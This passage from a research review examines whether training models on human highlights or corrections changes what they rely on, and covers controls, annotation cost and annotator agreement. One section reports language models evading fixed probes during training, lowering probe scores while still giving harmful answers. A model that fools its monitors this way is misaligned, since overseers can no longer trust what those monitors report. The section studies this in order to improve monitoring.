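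The main test set changes which answers are common for each type of question. If "white" is the usual answer to "What colour...?" in training, another colour might be the usual one in testing. A model that guesses from the question alone therefore does badly. Shrestha and colleagues trained models with the real marks, with reversed marks that gave the most weight to the least relevant regions, and with random marks. The table shows accuracy in percent on this test set and on an ordinary one that keeps the usual answers.

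| Marks | HINT, changed answers | SCR, changed answers | HINT, usual answers | SCR, usual answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 40.1 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| From people | 48.2 | 49.1 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| Reversed | 48.0 | 49.2 | 60.3 | 59.1 |
| Random | 48.1 | 49.1 | 59.5 | 61.4 |
| Random, redrawn on each pass | 48.1 | 49.2 | 59.4 | 61.5 |

On the changed answers, HINT gained 8.1 points with real marks and 8.0 with random ones. The versions trained with real and with meaningless marks were both right or both wrong on about 90% of the questions. Every version's accuracy on its training data fell, from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the methods work by making the model rely less on which answers were common in training.

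They then produced the same effect without any marks, by adding a term that pushes the score of every possible answer towards zero. For a correct answer with score $p$, the two terms together are

$$-\ln p - \ln(1-p)$$

The sum is smallest at $p = 0.5$, so giving a common answer a high probability no longer lowers the loss. A model trained with this simple penalty scored 48.2% on the changed answers, and up to 48.9% when the penalty was applied to only 1% of the training questions.

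Human marks had some effect on the explanations. The region that most influenced a correct answer was among the three most relevant regions more often with human marks than with meaningless ones. But this happened for only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's, and the difference did not improve accuracy on the changed answers.

### Methods that pass the control

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) replied with *VisFIS*, a method whose gains disappear when the marks are random. It trains a model to answer correctly from the marked regions alone and to be uncertain when it sees only the unmarked ones. It also penalises gradients on unmarked regions and pulls all the gradients towards the marks. The table shows accuracy in percent on three collections of questions, again with changed answers. One version, a control without annotations, learned to answer from random subsets of the regions.

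| Collection | Ordinary training | Random subsets | VisFIS, real marks | VisFIS, random marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-XAI | 36.8 | 39.1 | 43.8 | 33.3 |
| GQA | 31.8 | 31.7 | 34.9 | 29.9 |
| VQA-HAT | 28.8 | 29.3 | 31.2 | 27.5 |

Random marks made VisFIS worse than ordinary training, so the content of the real marks mattered. Comparing VisFIS with the random-subset control gives a better estimate of how much. On CLEVR-XAI, VisFIS beat ordinary training by 7.0 points, but the control also beat it by 2.3. The marks for CLEVR-XAI and GQA came from stored descriptions of what each question was about. Only VQA-HAT uses marks that people made while answering questions, and there VisFIS beat the control by 1.9 points.

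Ying and colleagues also examined about four million individual predictions. Where the attributions were faithful, the model was right about 90% of the time when they matched the marks most closely and about 12.5% of the time when they matched least. Where the attributions were unfaithful, the match had almost no relation to accuracy. This is a correlation, but it suggests why plausibility alone is a poor measure of success. Models trained with VisFIS matched the marks less closely than ordinarily trained models but answered more questions correctly.

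A second reply is that the training data are at fault. These models receive a list of objects that another program has detected in the image. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found that only 30% of the GQA training questions came with all the objects needed to answer them. Most methods also choose the "relevant" objects by location alone, so an object counts as evidence even if it is misidentified. If the program labels a cow as a horse, the model may learn to rely on the "horse" to answer a question about the cow.

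When Reich and Schultz supplied the missing information during training, VisFIS raised accuracy on changed answers by 3.3 points, compared with 0.9 before the repair. Attention supervision, which had lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, now raised it by 1.4. Matching objects by what they were as well as by location worked better than matching by location alone, which is further evidence that the content of a correction can matter. However, the repairs brought no consistent benefit on VQA-HAT, and they require detailed descriptions of every image, which ordinary datasets lack.

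### Random words in place of explanations

Large language models show a similar mixture of effects. In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to rate how natural a conversation sounds, using scores and explanations written by other language models. On 500 conversations rated by experts, learning to produce explanations as well as scores cut the mean squared error by a third, from 0.0175 to 0.0117.

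The researchers then replaced each explanation with random words, which gave worse results than the real explanations. Words drawn from all the explanations still gave better results than training on scores alone, and words drawn only from explanations for the same score did better still. Random dictionary words helped on some collections but not on others.

Shah and colleagues suggest that the nonsense acts as noise that keeps the model from fitting the training scores too closely. Their results only partly support this, because dictionary words are also noise but helped less reliably. Words drawn from the explanations carry information about the task even out of order. For example, if "robotic" appears mainly with low scores, a model can learn from the word alone.

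### How much of the gain is human knowledge?

Regularisation, which is anything that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely, can be useful whatever its source. A developer who expects the common answers to change could reasonably use HINT. But the penalty that Shrestha and colleagues devised works about as well without human highlights, and both methods lower accuracy when the common answers stay the same. There is no reason to pay people for highlights if a method provides only regularisation.

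A gain shows that people passed knowledge to the model only to the extent that training with meaningless marks or without annotations cannot reproduce it. That part of the gain was 0.1 of 8.1 points for HINT and 4.7 of 7.0 points for VisFIS on CLEVR-XAI. Stacey and colleagues' attention supervision also passed a test of this kind, since shuffled targets did not help.

A model can pass such a test without relying on the marked words. For example, highlights might help a network learn better representations early in training without making its later predictions depend on those words. Testing for reliance requires measures like ALTI and DecompX, or edits to the evidence.

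### Training on signals from inside large models

The same difficulty arises in recent work on large language models that uses a probe's score as a training signal. A probe is a small classifier that uses a network's internal activations to predict a property of the output, such as whether an answer is dishonest. The model may learn to change the score while behaving as before.

In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), models evaded the probes this way when the probes stayed fixed. In the experiments on harmful answers, the probe loss fell to zero, but the models still gave many harmful answers. Refitting the probes after every training step worked much better. It raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score for honesty under pressure from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe, with almost no loss of general ability. New probes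 fitted after training still detected dishonesty almost perfectly. In the experiments on harmful answers, though, models often produced garbled or evasive text where a plain refusal would have been better, because a probe does not specify what a good answer looks like.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to reward a model for withdrawing or correcting false statements. During training, the probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training could not earn reward just by changing its own activations. The full system, which also flagged doubtful claims and chose among 32 possible corrections, reduced false statements by 58%, while the trained model alone reduced them by 10%. The reward probes worked as well on the trained model as on the original, although Prasad and colleagues warn that stronger training might change this.

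How the probe's score is used in training may also matter. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) compared two ways of using it to train a 1-billion-parameter model. When they used the score only to choose which of several answers the model should prefer, toxic replies fell from 23% to about 15%, and the probes stayed accurate. When they used it as a direct penalty during training on toxic comments, toxicity fell only from 38% to 35%, and the probes used in training became slightly less accurate. New probes detected toxicity well in both cases. Each result comes from a single run.

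These studies are more encouraging than the results with top-layer attention, but they test something slightly different. An accurate new probe shows that the network still contains information about dishonesty or toxicity, but not which words or facts the model used to produce its answer.

### Checks for future studies

A study that claims to have changed what a model relies on should include these checks:

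1. Explain the model with at least one method that training did not use, preferably one that covers every layer, and test by deleting words whether that method is faithful. Scores from different methods are not interchangeable. In *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026), the same model scored 0.59 for plausibility with one method and 0.52 with another.
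2. Repeat the training with shuffled or random marks, and with a good regulariser that needs no marks. Tune these controls as carefully as the main method.
3. Change the evidence directly. If replacing "Spielberg" with "Smith" still changes the prediction, the model still uses the name. Shrestha and colleagues recommend artificial datasets in which the correct evidence is known for every example.
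4. Report accuracy on the training data and on ordinary test data as well. Shrestha and colleagues treat a large drop in training accuracy as a warning sign. A small drop may only mean that the model has given up a shortcut.
5. Train each version many times and report the spread. With three runs, one or two failures of the ordinary model can look like a benefit of the highlights.
6. Test on out-of-domain data instead of inferring the result from explanations. Ying and colleagues tried to predict out-of-domain accuracy from in-domain accuracy and three measures of whether a model used the right regions. In-domain accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.86 with the result, and adding the three measures did not improve it.

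## What does the feedback cost, and how reliable is it?

All these methods need corrections, which usually come from people. Those people could label more examples in the time they spend marking evidence. People also make mistakes, disagree about the evidence, and sometimes cannot say why they chose a label.

### How long highlights take

The finding that highlighting roughly doubles annotation time comes from four people, two of whom co-wrote the study. Zaidan and colleagues timed them as they labelled 50 film reviews, then as they labelled and highlighted 50 others. The table gives their times in minutes per kilobyte (about 1,000 characters of text).

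| Annotator | Label only | Label and highlights | Ratio | Phrases per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| Student 2 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 4.5 | 10.1 |
| Author 1 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 1.9 | 6.5 |
| Author 2 | 0.42 | 1.01 | 2.4 | 11.4 |

The student with the ratio of 4.5 was the fastest of the four at labelling, so highlighting added a lot of time in proportion. All four worked faster when they labelled and highlighted in one pass than when they did the two separately, because choosing a label already involves finding some evidence for it.

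These annotators could leave some of the evidence unmarked. Annotation took much longer when DeYoung and colleagues asked for all the relevant evidence, so that they could test how much of it a model had found. A film review took five minutes on average. A passage of 800 to 1,500 tokens took crowd workers 21 minutes, and a medical document took specialists 31 minutes and cost about $13.

Joshi and colleagues measured a similar ratio on short film reviews. Crowd workers took 141 seconds to label a review, 110 seconds to highlight one whose label they already knew, and 263 seconds to do both, about 1.9 times as long as labeling alone. These times are long for such short texts, so the ratio is probably more informative than the seconds.

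Highlights can take much less time to collect if people only have to give one piece of evidence. In *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) had crowd workers judge whether web pages were relevant to a search. In one version, the workers also pasted in two or three sentences from the page to support their judgement. Workers who had completed at least 20 tasks took 29 seconds with the excerpt and 27 without it. Newcomers took longer to get used to the version with excerpts. Only 8% of workers reached 20 tasks, but this group made about half of all the judgements.

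Asking for an excerpt also improved the labels. The accuracy of a single worker rose from 65% to 80%, even though the researchers ignored the excerpts when calculating it. Agreement between workers rose from 0.61 to 0.79, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is probably because guessing no longer saves time, since workers would still have to find a passage that fits the guess.

### A budget example

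If a team has time to label 1,000 film reviews, and highlighting doubles the time per review, it could label and highlight 500 instead. Highlighting is the better choice if it raises accuracy more than labeling another 500 reviews would.

Training on 500 highlighted reviews would probably work as well as training on 1,000 labelled ones, or slightly better. Two experiments made similar comparisons. Zaidan and colleagues' classifier scored 86.9% when trained on 800 labelled reviews. Doubling the number of labelled reviews raised this to 88.5%, while highlighting the original 800 raised it to 89.3%. In *Evaluating Explanations*, BERT also did slightly better with 600 highlighted reviews than with 1,200 labelled ones.

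That small advantage depends on how fast people highlight. If labelling one review costs one unit of time, and labelling and highlighting it costs $r$ units, then $n$ reviews with highlights on $h$ of them cost

$$(n-h) + r\,h$$

With $r = 4.5$, as for the second student, a budget of 1,000 units pays for only 222 highlighted reviews.

Highlighting only some of the reviews is a safer plan. Zaidan and colleagues' classifier scored 89.2% with highlights on half of the 800 reviews, almost as high as with highlights on all of them. Annotating this half-highlighted set takes 1,200 units if $r$ is 2 and 1,600 if $r$ is 3. Even at the higher ratio, it takes no longer than 1,600 plain labels and gives slightly better accuracy. The team with 1,000 units and a ratio of 2 could label about 667 reviews and highlight half of them.

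Zaidan and colleagues also kept a random share of the phrases in every review, to imitate a less thorough annotator. This worked about as well as keeping all the phrases in a share of the reviews. A real annotator in a hurry would mark the most obvious phrases, which could be either more or less useful than a random selection.

All these accuracies were measured in-domain, where shortcuts still work, so the comparison can undervalue highlights. The comparison also changes if the labels already exist, because at Joshi and colleagues' annotation speeds, highlighting a labelled review takes less time than labelling a new one.

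### Choosing which examples to show

A team that highlights only some of its texts has to choose which ones. Joshi and colleagues tried five selection rules. Their best rule, which picked the reviews where the model's top word scores were lowest, worked well with highlights for 5% of the training set. Another rule, closer to ordinary active learning, picked the reviews where the model gave the correct label the lowest probability. With half of the training set highlighted, this rule gave an average accuracy of 76.7% on long film reviews, compared with 89.8% both for a random half and for no highlights. The three runs differed so widely (a standard deviation of 19 points) that at least one must have gone badly wrong. Reviews where a model gives the correct label a low probability are often ambiguous or mislabelled, which could make their highlights unreliable.

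For live correction, some of the studies that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni reviewed show people only the model's wrong predictions on held-out data. This saves effort but leaves out predictions that are right for the wrong reasons. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest explaining a group of predictions together, such as all the harmless messages that a filter flagged as abusive. None of the studies they reviewed had tried this.

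Selecting examples by the model's uncertainty can also mislead the person correcting the model about how good it is. *Machine Guides, Human Supervises* (Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso, 2020) calls this narrative bias. If the model is confidently wrong about a whole kind of example, this method never selects that kind. The person then sees predictions and explanations only where the model does reasonably well, and comes to trust it too much.

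### Explaining the whole model at once

Their remedy, explanatory guided learning, lets the person choose the examples:

1. The program trains a classifier on the examples it has.
2. It fits a small decision tree that imitates the classifier and turns the tree into a list of rules, usually between 5 and 30.
3. The person looks for a wrong rule and supplies an example that contradicts it.
4. The program adds the example to the training data and starts again.

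One rule from hepatitis records predicts death for patients aged 39 to 48 whose blood level of a certain enzyme is above 73. A doctor could judge that rule far faster than hundreds of individual predictions.

Popordanoska and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data, with 100 red points in 25 small clusters scattered among 941 blue points. Active learning based on uncertainty kept querying the red clusters it had already found. Its average F1 over 100 rounds was 0.52, compared with 0.70 for guided learning. Guided learning had the best or joint best score on eight of 15 ordinary datasets, and on seven of the 15 after the researchers planted regions of confident error in each. A large gain in accuracy therefore appeared only on the artificial data, which was designed to illustrate the problem.

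The narrative bias scores favour guided learning much more strongly, but they are hard to interpret. Popordanoska and colleagues subtract the classifier's F1 on test data from its F1 on the examples the person works with. A positive score means that those examples make the classifier look better than it is. On the artificial data, active learning scored 0.34 and guided learning −0.69. But the guided learning score does not show that people would form an accurate view of the classifier, because the person picks out its mistakes, so its F1 on those examples is close to zero by design.

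The rules also only approximate the classifier, so a person may sometimes correct a fault that exists only in the rules. The rules' predictions usually matched the classifier's with an F1 above 0.8. Reading all the rules takes more concentration than reading one explanation. Popordanoska and colleagues suggest using single explanations most of the time and showing the rules occasionally, for example when new corrections have stopped changing the model.

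For text, a list of words takes less work than any other correction that covers a whole collection. The lists of sentiment words that Joshi and colleagues tried required no new annotation. On the film review contrast set, gradient training scored 83.5% with the lists and 81.5% with highlights on every review. But a list treats a word the same way in every context, which may be one reason the lists did worse on the artificial texts.

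### Highlights produced by programs

Long before large language models, *Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification* (2010) reported that a program's highlights helped a sentiment classifier as much as human ones. Either the program found the same useful words as people, or much of the benefit did not depend on human judgement. Only a control with random highlights could show which explanation is right.

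Language models can now draft annotations for people to revise. *LLMs Accelerate Annotation for Medical Information Extraction* (2023) tested this on 216 documents, with annotators marking details such as drug doses. In the usual procedure, one person marked a document in 17.6 minutes and another revised the marks in 9.1 minutes. When a language model wrote the first version, a person revised it in 11.3 minutes, and quality fell by about 1%. Human time fell by 58%, mostly because nobody had to mark the document from scratch.

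The time saving was smaller in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), where people labelled ambiguous videos. Machine suggestions cut the average time from 190 to 146 seconds, or 23% (confidence interval 12% to 33%).

Neither task is the same as highlighting the reasons for a label. A drug dose is either in the text or not, but people can reasonably choose different evidence for the same label. A reviewer who finds "Spielberg" already highlighted may leave it, and a language model that has learned the same shortcut could highlight the name in thousands of reviews. Close agreement with people would make machine highlights plausible, but it would not show that they improve a model. To check both agreement and improvement, developers could have people highlight a small sample without seeing the machine's highlights, then train separate models on the machine's highlights,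 the human ones and random ones.

### How far people agree on the evidence

People agree on labels much more than on highlights. Any two of Zaidan and colleagues' four annotators chose the same label for 92% to 97% of reviews. The researchers counted two highlighted phrases as a match if they overlapped at all. Of the phrases marked by the annotator who marked fewest, 80% matched a phrase from the annotator who marked most, but only 40% matched in the other direction. Much of the apparent disagreement was therefore a difference in thoroughness. Between 76% and 91% of each annotator's phrases matched a phrase from at least one other annotator.

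Some disagreements were about meaning. One annotator highlighted "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as a reason to call a review positive, while another highlighted part of the same sentence as a reason to call the review negative.

In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) asked whether such differences follow age and ethnicity. They recruited six groups of annotators: Black, Latino and white people, half of them under 36 and half over 37. After exclusions, 744 people each labelled about ten texts and highlighted the words that justified their labels. The texts came from two collections of reviews and one of common-sense questions, and one person from each group annotated each text. Most collections ask annotators to justify a correct label they are given, but here people justified their own choice, because people often explain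 someone else's decision badly.

All six annotators chose the same label for 58% of the texts in one review collection, 44% in the other, and 32% of the common-sense questions. Jakobsen and colleagues compared highlights only on these texts, so that differences in highlights could not come from differences in labels. On average, white annotators' highlights were the most similar to those of other groups, and young Black annotators' were the least similar, especially on reviews. Agreement on highlights was lowest for the common-sense questions. For example, two people can agree that a line of people outside is most likely to be at a bus depot, but one highlights "people standing" and the other "a line outside".

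They also compared the highlights with attributions from 16 language models trained only on labels. For reviews, the attributions generally matched older annotators better than younger ones of the same ethnicity, though young white annotators were an exception in one collection. The models matched no group closely. With one attribution method, token F1 averaged 0.29, and the gap between the best-matched and worst-matched groups averaged 0.054. Larger models predicted the labels better but usually matched people's highlights less well.

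Because only one person from each group annotated each text, the study cannot show whether people from different groups disagree more than people from the same group. Jakobsen and colleagues also warn that a model may be less reliable for people whose reasons differ from those it relies on, but they did not test this. Still, a team that trains a model to match highlights from one kind of annotator is choosing whose reasons the model learns.

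### Right label, poor explanation

A person can be good at labelling and still give poor explanations. Hartmann and Sonntag summarise an argument by Tan (2021) that explaining a label takes deeper knowledge than choosing it. For example, a reader may recognise a sarcastic review from its overall tone but, when asked for evidence, mark a few words that seem negative. The highlight then does not describe how the reader reached the label. Checking annotators' labels against known answers would not reveal this problem, because the label is correct.

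Tan also points out that explanations are subjective and incomplete. A highlight cannot express knowledge that is not in the text, such as the fact that a dog cannot swim and sleep at once.

According to Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, Ghai and colleagues (2021) found that people correcting a model focus on the few features that differ most from what they expected and ignore the rest. Crossing out "Spielberg" therefore doesn't mean that someone approves of the other words in the explanation. The same study found that people, especially those without technical training, are bad at adjusting numerical weights. They can tell that a weight of 2.0 for "Spielberg" is too high, but not whether "moving" should have 1.2 or 2.5.

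This is a difficulty for methods that require exact numbers. Dix and colleagues propose sliders that would let a doctor assign an importance of 0.8 to a high white blood cell count, 0.4 to fever and 0.2 to the patient's history. Michiels and colleagues' method could use such values. Crossing out a feature or ranking one above another requires less precision.

Explanations can also reduce the quality of the feedback. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni cite a 2018 study in which people who saw all the inner workings of a model were worse at finding its flaws, probably because there was too much to take in. In a 2016 study, more detailed explanations led some users to agree with wrong predictions. People in a 2009 study understood rules and keywords more easily than similar training examples, and some could not see why the absence of a word would make a model more certain.

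### Trust and frustration

When the people who correct a model also use it, their reactions matter too. Smith-Renner and colleagues found that explanations of a poor email classifier lowered trust and increased frustration, because they exposed its faults. Letting people give feedback reduced the frustration and restored some of the trust. People were most frustrated when they saw an explanation but had no way to respond. Honeycutt and colleagues (2020), by contrast, found that people who gave feedback trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, whether or not it had improved.

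Smith-Renner and colleagues applied the feedback only after the sessions, so participants never saw the classifier change. The benefit must have come from being able to respond, particularly for people who had just seen a bad explanation. Honeycutt and colleagues instead compared systems that improved after feedback with systems that did not, and found that improvement did not prevent a loss of trust. Looking for errors may make people more aware of them, and being unable to report an error they have already seen may be even more annoying. This would explain both results, but neither study tested it directly.

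Lower trust is not always a bad result, since people should trust a poor classifier less. The practical risk is that people stop giving feedback. Some participants in Smith-Renner and colleagues' study expected the classifier to improve after the session even if they had given no feedback, so developers may disappoint people unless they report what changed.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni conclude that it is safer to collect corrections from developers or subject experts than from end users. If end users' knowledge is essential, they suggest inferring feedback from how people use the system, or collecting it in a separate survey without telling respondents that it concerns the product. The survey would protect trust only by keeping people uninformed, which is a serious drawback for a method meant to make models more open.

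### What simulated feedback hides

Simulated feedback avoids all these human problems, so it cannot measure them. Of the 15 studies that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni list, seven recruited particular participants, three used crowd workers, four used simulation, and one did not report which it used. In three of the four simulations, the program corrected wrong labels in the training data. The fourth, by Teso and Kersting, simulated a person correcting the words in an explanation.

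Simulated feedback is much more common in the research on images and concepts. A program supplied the masks in Friedrich and colleagues' benchmark, the class rules for CLEVR-Hans, and all the feedback in the tests of explanatory guided learning. The large text experiments use human highlights, but the annotators marked them without seeing the model's explanations. Few studies have therefore had a person look at what a particular model did, notice a fault and correct it.

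A simulated person sees every fault and never gets tired, distracted or annoyed. Simulation is useful for checking whether a method could work, because a method that fails with perfect corrections is unlikely to succeed with worse ones. But it cannot show how long people would take to correct explanations, or whether they would understand an explanation well enough to find the fault.

Popordanoska and colleagues tried to make their simulated person more realistic by adding inattention. The program picks rule $i$ for correction with probability

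$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(\theta m_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\theta m_j)}$$

where $m_i$ is 1 minus the rule's F1, so worse rules have higher values, and $\theta$ sets how attentive the person is. Suppose there are two rules, with F1 scores of 0.5 and 0.9. With $\theta = 10$, the simulated person picks the worse rule 98% of the time, and with $\theta = 1$ only 60% of the time. In tests on three datasets, less attention did little harm on two and slightly helped on the third, where choosing examples at random worked better anyway.

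However, the program simulates a person who is careless but never wrong. After picking a rule, it always finds a real error if there is one and gives the correct label. Real people may share a wrong belief about what counts as evidence, and collecting more corrections from them would then reinforce the mistake. Friedrich and colleagues' tests with arbitrary masks are closer to this problem, and one of their methods failed badly in those tests.

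### Making corrections more reliable

Pooling several people's marks reduces the effect of individual slips. If three people each judge a word correctly 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. This triples the annotation work and does not correct errors that people share. Majority voting can also erase a minority view. If one person from each of Jakobsen and colleagues' six groups marks a text, a word that only one of them considers important disappears. Averaging the marks keeps it with a weight of one sixth.

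Having a second person review a judgement can take less time than collecting many independent ones. Kutlu and colleagues showed a second worker the first worker's label and excerpt, and asked them to confirm or change the label. The pair was 85% accurate, compared with 84% for five workers voting without excerpts. At the speeds of experienced workers, the pair needed about 55 seconds and the five voters needed 135. EluciDebug also lets people review and undo their own corrections.

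Developers can also give doubtful corrections less influence. Zaidan and colleagues built this into their use of contrast examples. For a review $x_i$ with label $y_i$ (1 or −1) and a copy $v_{ij}$ without one of the highlighted phrases, they required

$$y_i\,(w \cdot x_i - w \cdot v_{ij}) \ge \mu\,(1-\xi_{ij})$$

Here $w$ contains the word weights, $\mu$ is the required drop in the total, and $\xi_{ij}$ measures how far the classifier falls short of it. Training adds $C_{\text{contrast}} \sum \xi_{ij}$ to the quantity it minimises, so $C_{\text{contrast}}$ sets how heavily each shortfall is penalised. In the toy classifier, deleting "moving" lowers the total from 2.5 to 2.0. If $\mu$ is 1, this is half the required drop, and $\xi$ is 0.5. A large $C_{\text{contrast}}$ pushes the weight of "moving" up, while a small one allows the weight to stay low when the highlight conflicts with the rest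 of the data.

Zaidan and colleagues gave every highlight the same weight, which they chose using held-out reviews. A developer could instead weight each highlight separately. Dix and colleagues suggest giving more weight to explanations from people with more expertise. Agreement between annotators is another possible guide, but the evidence for it is mixed. When Kutlu and colleagues discarded judgements whose excerpts did not resemble anyone else's, the accuracy of five workers' pooled judgements rose from 92% to 96%. In a 2018 study by some of the same researchers, similar filtering lowered accuracy.
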